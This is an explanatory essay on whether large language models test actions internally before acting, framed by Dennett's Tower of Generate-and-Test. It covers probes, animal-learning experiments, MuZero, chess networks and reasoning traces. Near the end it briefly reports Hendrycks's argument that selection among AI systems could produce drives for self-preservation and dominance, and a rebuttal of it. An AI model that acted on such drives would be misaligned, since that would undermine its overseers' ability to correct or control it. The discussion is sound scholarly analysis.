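# Popperian foresight in large language models: world models, internal simulation and written reasoning

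## Dennett's four kinds of creature, and how a language model produces text

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It is an open question whether they can also look ahead, that is, work out where an action would lead and drop it if the result looks bad. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026) discuss this question using the terms of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sorted creatures into four kinds according to how they come by good behaviour. One kind, which Dennett called Popperian after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, tests an action internally before performing it. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro label this level "foresight". They write that humans clearly have it, but that it is not clear that language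 models do. To them, the "reasoning" abilities of some recent models seem far short of an internal model of the world, though they also cite contrary evidence from Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, who studied models trained on computer programs.

Popperian foresight means predicting and judging the consequences of candidate actions before acting, so as to reject bad ones without trying them. A chess player's candidates are moves, while a language model's might be the next few words, a plan for a whole answer, or a command to another program.

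### The Tower of Generate and Test

Dennett worked on the scheme for over twenty years. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he traced it to a 1974 paper on the law of effect, the principle that animals repeat behaviour that has worked. The best-known versions are in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), where he called it the Tower of Generate-and-Test. A generate-and-test process produces variants and keeps those that pass some test. Natural selection is the oldest example, and Dennett claimed that each higher floor of the tower repeats the pattern in a form that finds good moves more efficiently.

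Darwinian creatures are the most basic of the four kinds. Blind mutation and recombination of genes produce varied organisms, and those better suited to their environment leave descendants. The individual cannot learn from experience. Inherited routines can still produce complex behaviour, such as dam-building in beavers. Dennett describes an experiment in which the researcher L. Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The routine works well wherever the sound of running water comes from a leak, and a beaver can follow it without understanding what a dam is for.

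Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try actions one by one and become more or less likely to repeat each one depending on its result. For example, a pigeon happens to peck a disc, gets grain, and then pecks the disc more often. Dennett also put the artificial neural networks of the 1990s in this group, because they started with more or less random wiring and training adjusted their connections. He thought people underestimated what such training could achieve, but said there were some cognitive tricks that nobody had yet trained these networks to perform.

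Learning by trial and error works as long as no early error kills the learner. Popperian creatures reduce that risk by rejecting the worst options before trying anything in the world. Dennett proposed that they do this with an "inner environment", a structure inside the creature that favours, more often than not, the same actions the real world would reward. He argued that this structure must contain a lot of information about the real world, because nothing else could make the filtering worth having. It does not have to be a replica of the world. To avoid touching a hot stove, for example, a creature needs information about what touching it would do, in a form that counts against the act when the idea comes up.

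Dennett's clearest animal example comes from experiments on rats in the 1930s and 1940s. Experimenters let rats wander through a maze that held no food or other reward. When the experimenters later added something the rats valued, these rats found it much faster than rats new to the maze. No reward had reinforced a particular route, so the rats had evidently learned something about the layout that they could use later. Dennett's human example is the flight simulator, in which a pilot can find out which moves fail without crashing an aeroplane. He adds that pilots who merely read a book about every contingency they might meet would also be learning in a Popperian way, though perhaps less effectively. On his account, a creature can get the information by inheritance, experience or reading, as long as it can use that information to filter out bad moves when it needs to act.

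Looking ahead with an internal model lets a system avoid disaster and also make "stage-setting" moves, which bring no benefit now but prepare a later move that does. For example, a chess player might give up a pawn to open a line for the rook. Dennett took the idea of stage-setting from John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms.

Dennett's motto for the Popperian floor comes from Popper, who said that this design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) traces the phrase to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge on 8 November 1977, and quotes it with "theories" instead of "hypotheses". It was the first Darwin Lecture, according to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010), and the journal *Dialectica* printed it in 1978 as "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind". The lecture covered much more than animal behaviour. In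 a passage excerpted in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution*, Popper takes back his earlier description of natural selection as "almost tautological".

Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, occupy the top floor. They bring tools from their culture into the inner environment. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which takes intelligence to design and lets whoever receives it act intelligently with much less thought. Words are the most important of these tools because they improve both the options a thinker comes up with and the tests the thinker applies to them. Dennett suspected that language also governs how far ahead anyone can look. Long trains of thought wander unless something keeps them on course, and he found it plausible that people do this by giving themselves reminders and instructions in words.

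People occupy all four floors, since they have inherited reflexes, form habits through reward, think before they act and borrow the thoughts of others. Which animals reach the Popperian floor depends on the criterion. Dennett admitted fish and reptiles, while Godfrey-Smith requires an internal assessment of consequences and is sure only of people. Dennett meant the tower as a simplification, and in his *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) he called the four creatures "cartoons or caricatures" of real kinds of mind. He also described cases in between. For example, a rat that falls ill once after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on. Dennett thought the rat relies on an association with smell, so an experimenter can easily trick it, and that this association is a simple substitute for the quickly updated internal model that the rat's behaviour suggests.

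Behaviour can therefore mislead us about the process that produces it. Dennett imagined a child who watches a weaverbird build a nest and then copies it, one blade of grass at a time. A film of the two would show the same steps in the same order, but the processes in their brains might have very little in common. Researchers could tell the processes apart by giving both builders unusual obstacles and seeing which one copes. With a language model, they can also record every number the program computes to produce a word.

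### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has about 50,000. Given the text "The pan had been on the flame for an hour. She picked it up with a", the program cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers.

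The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at a later one, so the vector at the final "a" can reflect "pan" and "flame". Another operation then transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state because it does not appear in the output, but anyone with access to the network can print it.

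After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score *s* for every token on the list. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token *i* | context) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

In the example, "towel" might get a probability of 0.4, "cloth" 0.3, and "Tuesday" close to 0. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. Each run from the input to the prediction of the next token is called a forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

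Within one forward pass, computation moves up through the layers without looping back, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can contain. Generating more tokens allows more steps, up to the maximum length of the text, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Looking ahead could therefore take place in the hidden states, which a reader of the text would not see, or in the text itself.

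Nobody writes the rules by which the layers transform the vectors. The rules depend on adjustable numbers called parameters (175 billion in GPT-3), and training sets their values. In next-token training, the network receives text that people have written and assigns a probability to each token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, for each token is

loss = −log p(actual next token | context)

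With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 for the right token gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro regard this process as a kind of evolution and the resulting models as Darwinian creatures. They say a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training material. They got the figure from ChatGPT, but the arithmetic is correct. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which would take about that long to read at 150 words a minute without sleep.

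After this training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In the best-known variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores derive from people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning resembles Skinner's conditioning and shares the term "reinforcement" with it.

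A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. The training typically uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and often the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Researchers call the intermediate text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens and may contain several attempts at a problem, some of them abandoned. The model produces the trace with the same kind of forward passes as any other text, and the trace affects the answer because it is part of the input when the model writes the answer.

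OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro judge that "reasoning" versions fall far short of a world model, but the three works they cite for this claim are from 2023 and 2024, when there were few or no reasoning models to study.

### Probes and causal interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network represents the pan as hot. The word "hot" does not occur in the sentence, so if the information is anywhere it must be in the hidden states. The researcher collects several thousand sentences about pans, some hot and some cold, runs the model on each, and saves the hidden state *h* at, say, the last token in layer 40. The next step is to fit a probe, a small model that reads a piece of information out of hidden states. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and squeezes it into a probability:

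p(hot) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on some of the sentences and tests the probe on the rest. If the probe classifies nearly all of those correctly, the hidden states carry information about whether the pan is hot.

A probe can score well even if the network hasn't worked out the fact being tested. If every hot pan in the collection sits on a flame, a probe that detects the word "flame" will score perfectly. A probe with many layers of its own could also work out facts that the network never did. Researchers guard against these problems by keeping the probe simple, varying the sentences, and fitting the same probe to a network with random parameters for comparison.

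The other problem is that the network may not use the information a probe finds, even when the probe itself is sound. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and later layers respond to some directions in that space and ignore others. Suppose all later computation depends on *h* only through another weighted sum, *u* · *h*, and *u* is at right angles to *w*, so that *u* · *w* = 0. Adding a multiple of *w* to *h* can then change the probe's output, but it doesn't change *u* · *h* or the prediction of the next token. This can easily happen. For instance, the network may keep a record of the word "flame" for grammatical purposes, and a probe could infer the temperature of the pan from that record even if the network never does.

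Dennett gives an example of the same gap in *Kinds of Minds*. He wrote that a whale's baleen embodies information about the food the whale eats. A biologist could learn a good deal about the whale's diet from the baleen, but that would not show that the whale's brain holds the information. This is why he required a Popperian creature to have information about the world in a form it can use to filter actions.

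Researchers use causal interventions to test whether a model uses a piece of information. They change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, the researcher stops the forward pass at layer 40, replaces *h* with *h* − *αw*, where *α* is large enough to flip the probe's output from hot to cold, and lets the remaining layers run. If the later layers use this information, "towel" and "cloth" should become less probable. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use. Researchers can also replace *h* with the hidden state from a run on a sentence about a cold pan, which avoids relying on the probe's *w*.

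Interventions need controls too. A large enough edit in any direction will disturb the output, so researchers compare their edit with a random one of the same size and look for the specific change they predicted rather than general damage. A null result is hard to interpret because the network may also hold the same information at another position or in another direction, and later layers may use that copy.

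## What testing an action internally requires

### The low bar and the high bar

Dennett's writings set two different standards for a Popperian creature. His picture of an inner environment where a creature can safely try out actions suggests a demanding standard. But he also counted fish and many invertebrates as Popperian, because they use general information about their surroundings to sort their options before they act. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mishandled his own hierarchy here. He argues that if past information only has to affect which behaviours an animal tries first, then classical conditioning is enough to make an animal Popperian.

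In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, an animal learns that one event predicts another. If a bell repeatedly rings shortly before food arrives, a dog that already salivates at food starts to salivate at the bell. A fish might learn in the same way that a certain shadow comes just before a predator, and dart away the next time the shadow appears. The fish passes the low bar, because information from its past shaped its behaviour in time to save it, and it needed no earlier reward for fleeing from shadows. But it already had the escape response from evolution, and learning only attached a new trigger. The fish didn't compare darting away with staying put, or work out where either would lead.

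Classical conditioning takes very little machinery. In Godfrey-Smith's sketch, neuron A responds to one event, such as food, and can make neuron C fire, which sets off the response. Neuron B responds to another event, such as a bell. When the bell and the food occur together, B and C fire together and the connection between them strengthens, until B can make C fire without A. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is capable of classical conditioning, and there is a report of it in a sea anemone. In the surveys Godfrey-Smith relies on, however, nobody has shown that the worm learns by trial and error, although there are borderline results. If classical conditioning were enough to make an animal Popperian, the worm would qualify without being known to be Skinnerian, which is odd because Dennett's tower places Skinnerian creatures one floor below Popperian ones.

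Godfrey-Smith himself requires more, including an internal assessor of consequences. This assessor works out what an action would bring about and counts that for or against the action. He also wants separate phases for generating options and testing them. Otherwise, he argues, the process loses the pattern of variation and selection that all the floors of the tower are supposed to share.

There is a case for setting a low bar for internal testing. Dennett cared about how creatures avoid fatal mistakes without having to make them first, and he thought simple mechanisms could be enough. One of his examples is an infant that has just learned to crawl. It will not venture onto a sheet of glass above a drop, even if its mother calls from the other side and it has never fallen. Dennett's explanation is that evolution made the thought of such an act set off a reaction, such as fear or nausea, that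 is strong enough to stop the infant. This reaction protects the infant whether or not anything in its brain forecasts a fall.

Any trained language model meets the low bar, though, so there is nothing to investigate. After "She picked it up with a", a trained model gives "Tuesday" almost no probability, so information from its training has filtered out a bad option before it could appear. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does the same. Testing a model against the high bar would tell us something we don't already know.

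### Four conditions

The high bar comes to four conditions:

1. **Candidates.** The system represents several possible actions without performing them. One of them can be doing nothing.
2. **Prediction.** It works out what each candidate would lead to.
3. **Evaluation.** It scores or ranks the predicted results.
4. **Control.** Its choice depends on the evaluation, so a different evaluation could have led to a different choice.

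A person who foresees a hangover, dreads it and orders another drink anyway meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The first and third conditions together cover Godfrey-Smith's separate phases, since the system must be able to represent an option that it then rejects. The phases don't have to alternate, because a network could score many candidates in parallel.

Let *s* be the present situation and *a* a candidate action. A transition model T predicts the next situation, T(*s*, *a*), and an evaluation V gives that situation a score. The system then picks the action with the best predicted result:

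chosen action = argmaxₐ V(T(*s*, *a*))

A cached policy π goes straight from the situation to the action:

chosen action = π(*s*)

Here π might be a table, a reflex or a large trained network. It can be extremely good, and someone else may have done a lot of planning to produce it, but using it doesn't involve predicting consequences.

A system that stores a score Q(*s*, *a*) for each action and picks the highest falls between the two. It compares candidate actions, but it need not represent what any of them would lead to. The infant at the edge of the glass may work like this, with a bad score attached to the act itself rather than to a predicted outcome.

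The formula is an idealisation. If results are uncertain, T can give several possible situations with probabilities, and the system can average their scores. A cautious system might only reject actions whose predicted score is too low, instead of looking for the best one, which is closer to what Popper had in mind. Looking several moves ahead means applying T repeatedly, and the amount of computation grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves in a chess position, there are about 27,000 sequences of three moves and 810,000 of four, so any program that looks far ahead has to choose which sequences to follow.

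T takes an action as one of its inputs, so classical conditioning is not enough to learn it. An animal that can only learn which events go together might learn that food follows the press of a lever, but this would not lead it to press the lever. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the psychologist Alex Taylor, in which an animal sees the wind shake a branch and some fruit fall. The animal could learn to expect fruit whenever the wind blows, or it could realise that shaking the branch itself would have the same effect. Only in the second case can it predict the result of an action it has never performed. Taylor and his colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that posed a similar problem, and only the children solved it. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Popperian testing may depend on this kind of causal reasoning, though he leaves open whether it could be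 done in other ways.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described much of this in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), three decades before Dennett's first paper on the subject. Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arose. He thought a model had to work like the thing it represented in the respects that mattered, but didn't have to look like it. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but gives the right tide heights because its parts combine their movements as the components of a tide combine.

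### A blocked route

Suppose two delivery robots make the same trip from a depot to a hospital every morning. The route over a bridge takes 10 minutes and the road around takes 15. Both robots have taken both routes many times, and both prefer the bridge. One morning they receive a message that the bridge is closed. A robot that goes to the bridge anyway spends 6 minutes getting there, 6 minutes coming back and 15 minutes on the road, or 27 minutes in all. The score of a trip is minus its length in minutes.

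The first robot has a transition model, and the message changes its prediction for T(depot, bridge) from "at the hospital after 10 minutes" to "at the hospital after 27 minutes". The robot compares −27 for the bridge with −15 for the road and takes the road on the first morning.

The second robot has only a stored score for each route, −10 for the bridge and −15 for the road. Nothing connects the message to these scores, so it sets off for the bridge. After each trip it moves the score of the route it took a fifth of the way towards the actual result:

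new score = old score + 0.2 × (result − old score)

| Morning | Stored score, bridge | Stored score, road | Second robot takes | Minutes | First robot takes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −15 | bridge | 27 | road | 15 |
| 2 | −13.4 | −15 | bridge | 27 | road | 15 |
| 3 | −16.1 | −15 | road | 15 | road | 15 |

The second robot loses 24 minutes before it switches. If it learned faster, replacing the old score completely after each trip, it would switch after one failure. But the first failure would happen at any learning rate, because the robot's scores change only after a trip. Dennett compared control systems of this sort to the "Need to Know" principle in espionage, where each agent gets only as much information as the job requires. He wrote that such a design amounts to a bet that the environment will meet the conditions under which the system works.

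Switching at once is evidence of a transition model only if the change is new to the system. Suppose the second robot's training had included many mornings with messages about closed bridges. The message would then be part of the situation *s*, and the robot could have learned the rule "bridge closed, take the road" without predicting anything. It would switch on the first morning, just like the first robot. It is hard to guarantee that a change is new to a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

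Psychologists have run similar tests on animals. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik built a maze with three paths to food. The first was the shortest and the third the longest, and the first two shared their final stretch. Rats learned to use the second path when a block closed the early part of the first. Then the experimenters blocked the shared stretch. After running into this block on the first path, most rats went back and took the third path without trying the second, although they were used to taking the second when the first was blocked. Other laboratories did not always get this result.

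Tolman and Honzik also ran the best-known experiment on latent learning, the finding Dennett used to show that rats are Popperian. One group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. The third group had been making many errors, but within a day or so of first finding food it did about as well as the rats that had always found it. In 1948 Tolman called the rats' knowledge of the layout, which is the material for T, a "cognitive map". Godfrey-Smith treats map-making as a separate step beyond Skinnerian learning. A map alone does not meet the four conditions, because the rat still has to use it to compare routes.

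In an outcome-devaluation test, the experimenter leaves the layout alone and changes what the result is worth. In the classic version, published by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Later, with no lever present, they ate the pellets and received an injection that made them ill. The experimenters then gave them the lever again, but no pellets came out, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing that its result was now unpleasant. They still pressed less than rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. No press had ever led to illness, so a stored score for pressing would have stayed high. The rats must have combined "pressing gives pellets" with "pellets are bad". Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) trained rats on two actions that earned different foods, then made one of the foods unpleasant. The rats favoured the action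 that earned the other food, so this version also tests the comparison between candidate actions.

Adams found in 1982 that the effect can wear off with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing as if the pellets had not been devalued. So rats doing the same task can depend on a prediction early in training and on a cached policy later.

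Even a revaluation that looks like reasoning may have a simpler cause. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime. Some of them then got an unsweetened lime drink, and these rats later preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet, as if they had worked out that the sugar must have come with the orange. Psychologists study this as a form of associative learning, and it doesn't involve choosing an action by its consequences. Replying to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) recommended taking the absence of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis unless the evidence requires giving it up. For a language model, the corresponding null hypothesis is that its behavior comes from a very good cached policy.

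### Some hard cases

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, meets all four conditions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it plans without being given the rules of the games. One network turns the current board or screen into a hidden state. A second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third estimates how good each hidden state is and which moves look promising there. A search program uses these networks to follow many lines of hypothetical moves, 800 for each real move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and uses the estimates from each line to evaluate its first move. At chess and shogi, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, and at Go it slightly surpassed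 it.

MuZero's hidden states only have to lead to correct predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to resemble a board. The learned model is a world model by Craik's standard, since it works like the game in the respects that matter for choosing a move, though someone who wanted T to give a picture of the next position might hesitate to call it one.

MuZero also has a cached policy. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search in Atari to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose the move, the program still played well. More search improved play slightly, up to about 100 simulations. They suggest that by the end of training the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search. Similarly, the rats that had already earned 500 pellets no longer seemed to take the value of the food into account. In such a case, we can't tell from good play whether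 the program is searching.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks that play without search. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million games, which gave 15.3 billion scores. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these scores. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network could not have memorised most of the answers.

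To choose a move, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move and takes the move with the highest score. This Q(*s*, *a*) design has candidates, an evaluation and control, but the network does not have to output the position that a move leads to. Ruoss and colleagues also built two other versions. One applies the rules of chess to get the next position and then scores it, which is V(T(*s*, *a*)) one move deep. The other copies Stockfish's choice, which is a cached policy. With small networks, the Q version solved 83.3% of puzzles, the V version 77.5% and the cached policy 65.7%. A system that uses an explicit transition model can therefore be the weaker player, although the Q version seems to have done best mainly because it had almost 30 times as much training data as the other two.

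In completely won positions, the large network sometimes makes aimless moves instead of finishing the game, because many moves score close to 100% and it has no record of which winning line it had started on. This is partly due to the training scores, which counted every forced checkmate as 100% regardless of how many moves it took. Still, one would expect this kind of mistake from a system that scores each move afresh and keeps no plan. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to settle such cases.

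The network may still have foresight. Stockfish's scores depend on future moves, and one way to predict the scores is to work out some of those moves inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might carry out a search step by step across its layers, and their networks did get better with more layers, up to about 16. Other researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network. The moves alone can't show whether a network looks ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives as an example of "long-term planning" a position where another network finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short. A network could find the king walk by looking ahead or by using a very good stored sense of which moves tend to score well.

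Some robots have an explicit simulator. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe small robots with a "consequence engine", which contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and a copy of the robot's own control program. Every half second, the engine typically generates about 30 possible next actions, simulates each one for 10 seconds into the future, and scores the results. It therefore simulates about 600 seconds for every second of real time. The scores influence what the robot does.

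These robots meet the four conditions, though they are much simpler than any fish. They do not learn, and their memory of the simulations is cleared after every cycle, so Winfield and Blackmore class them as Popperian but not Skinnerian. This fits Dennett's view that it doesn't matter how a creature got its information about the world. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee success. When two of the robots headed towards each other, they passed smoothly about four times out of five. In the remaining trials, both turned the same way and kept sidestepping into each other's path, as people sometimes do in a corridor.

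The conditions also have to make sense when no outside world is involved. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. She plans to claim that multiplying the first few primes together and adding 1 always gives a prime. Before using the claim, she tries some cases. She finds that 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 are prime, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 is not, because it equals 59 × 509. She replaces the claim with a weaker one, that the result has a prime factor missing from her list. Her candidates are steps in a proof, and she predicts by calculating what each step implies.

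*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning in mathematics and logic does not need a world model because it follows explicit rules, and that demanding one confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. This is reasonable if a world model has to represent physical surroundings. But if it can represent any domain with states and rules for changing them, a mathematician working on a proof has one, because she knows what her partial proof contains and what follows from adding a line.

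The mathematical case differs from the hot stove in that working out 59 × 509 in one's head is real multiplication, whereas imagining a burn doesn't burn anyone. The mathematician's trial is still a test in advance because she hasn't committed herself to the claim and can leave it out of the proof.

### Three places where a language model could do the testing

A language model could meet the four conditions in its hidden states, before it writes anything, or in its written reasoning, by writing out options and their consequences before it answers. A separate program could also do part of the work, for instance by asking the model for several options, getting a prediction for each and picking the best.

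Hidden states are the clearest case of something internal, but they allow only limited computation. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on intermediate results. They argue from complexity theory that one forward pass cannot carry out such a search for an unlimited number of steps. But the four conditions do not require unlimited steps. A model that compares two possible rhyme words by how well a line could lead up to each might need only a few layers.

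Written reasoning allows many more steps. Nwadike and colleagues cite William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's proof that a transformer writing *t* tokens in an idealised setting can carry out any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such writing internal. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) calls search "internal" when the model writes it out as text and "external" when an outer program runs it. Nwadike and colleagues call written steps "externalized" reasoning because an observer can inspect them.

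One argument for counting written reasoning as internal is that the model uses it to test an action before taking it. A reasoning model that writes "deleting this folder would also remove the backups" has not deleted anything. In a chess example from Schultz and colleagues, the model's immediate scores favour a move to d6. When the model writes out a small tree of moves and replies, it finds the only winning move, a capture on g6, without having played the bad one. People do much the same when they talk to themselves or use scratch paper. Dennett thought that language improved people's inner environment by giving them a new class of objects to contemplate, which they could go over in any order and at any speed. Winfield and Blackmore have proposed robots that would speak their simulations aloud, as in "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall". Such a robot would still be testing the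 turn without making it.

Nwadike and colleagues add the example of Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life could communicate only through a speech device. His reasoning was no worse for being hidden from others, so a step can be reasoning whether or not anyone can observe it. The comparison with a language model is limited, however, because Hawking went on thinking when the device was off, whereas a model that stops writing may lose the computation along with the record of it.

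On the other hand, writing a token is itself an action. The model can write "no, that fails" after a bad idea, but it cannot delete the idea. Seen this way, a reasoning trace is a series of actions in a text environment, and the model detects a bad step after taking it, which seems more Skinnerian than Popperian. The text can also have effects outside the trace if a user or another program reads it. And a model might write a careful comparison of options when something else had already determined its answer, in which case the trace would fail the control condition.

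Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify which action is being tested. If the action is giving the final answer, or running a command that deletes files, a written trace that precedes and affects the action can test it in advance. If the action is writing the next token, only the hidden states come early enough to test it. A reasoning model could therefore have foresight about its answers but not about individual tokens.

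When an outer program is involved, the model may supply only some of the four conditions. If a program gets ten ideas from a language model, runs each in an accurate simulator and picks the one with the highest score, the combination meets all four conditions. But the model has supplied only the candidates, which is a good reason not to credit it with the foresight of the whole system. Schultz and colleagues gave the model a larger share of the work by training it to provide the legal moves, the position after each move and the values, without a game engine. The outer program then only had to decide which lines to follow and compare the results.

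Ruling out every such arrangement would be inconsistent, though. MuZero's tree search is also a program that people wrote, and it uses trained networks for its predictions and values. The robots' consequence engine is separate software that runs alongside the control program. Few people would deny that MuZero looks ahead or that the simulator is inside the robot. If "the system" means the language model together with the program around it, the testing is internal to it.

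Wherever one draws the boundary, the program must test candidate actions without letting them take effect in the world. Dennett accepted flight simulators as an example of the Popperian trick, and an agent that tries a command on a copy of a disk does something similar. An agent that runs the command on the real disk, checks the damage and then tries something else is learning by trial and error.

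## Whether training by prediction rules foresight out

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro doubt that language models have foresight, partly on the grounds that training is evolution rather than learning. That would put the models on the Darwinian floor of Dennett's tower, where individuals neither learn nor look ahead. If the argument worked, we could tell whether language models have foresight without examining any trained model.

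Their main target is a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from it, so part of the grammar must be innate. Some researchers think language models refute this, because they pick up grammar from text alone. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that a model evolves its grammar, so its success tells us nothing about how children acquire theirs. Applied to foresight, the argument runs as follows:

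1. Training works by variation and selection.
2. The environment that does the selecting is a fixed archive of human text.
3. During training, the model does not act for rewards or contemplate future states.
4. Therefore training is a Darwinian process, and the trained model is a Darwinian creature.

### Mutation and gradient descent

In their comparison, the random parameters of an untrained network supply the initial variation, each update is a small mutation, and prediction error serves as the selection criterion. The population is the set of all possible parameter settings. But a training run normally has one network with one setting at a time, and the other settings don't compete or leave offspring.

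The updates aren't blind either. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, whereas backpropagation computes which way to move each parameter before any are changed. Godfrey-Smith mentions an older term for such processes, "instructive", meaning that the environment shapes the change directly instead of selecting among variants.

There is a good reply to the point about blindness. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme that adds a small random number to every parameter of a network and then checks the loss. If the loss has not risen, the change stays. If the loss has risen by Δ*U*, the change stays with probability exp(−βΔ*U*), where β sets how strict the test is. They showed that as the mutations get smaller, the network's average path becomes that of gradient descent, the method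 that standard training uses:

average change per step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss

Here σ is the typical size of a mutation. So blind mutation and selection can, on average, do the same thing as gradient descent. The result applies to a single network with very small mutations, not to schemes in which populations of networks interact. Gradient descent is still much more efficient, because in a space of *N* dimensions a random step typically has only about 1/√*N* of its length in the direction of the gradient. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that is about one part in 400,000.

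This correspondence doesn't help rule out foresight, though. If mutation and gradient descent lead to similar networks, we learn nothing new about what those networks can do by calling the process "evolution".

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also claim that models go through more generations of selection than life on Earth has in its entire history. This is far from true. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, or roughly 100,000 updates. Bacteria that divide once a day for three billion years go through about a trillion generations.

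### Other comparisons with evolution

Several writers think the evolution takes place among models rather than inside a training run. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe two processes of optimisation. One is training, which researchers usually compare to a child acquiring language. The other is the field's selection among models, in which those that do best on standard tests attract further work and the rest disappear. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, similarly treats a training run as the development of an individual. In his account, lineages of models evolve, since new models inherit weights, designs or data from old ones.

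This version has an actual population with inheritance. Its weakness is that engineers design the variants on purpose, as Chemla and Nefdt acknowledge when they contrast this with the blind evolution of animals. Dalla Riva's mathematics also assumes that a model's success in leaving descendants depends only on its performance, whereas a company may drop a good model because it costs too much to run.

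How much such differences matter depends on what we want to infer. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, so calling a process Darwinian isn't enough to support the prediction. Dog breeding also involves inheritance and selection, but breeders have used it to make dogs tamer.

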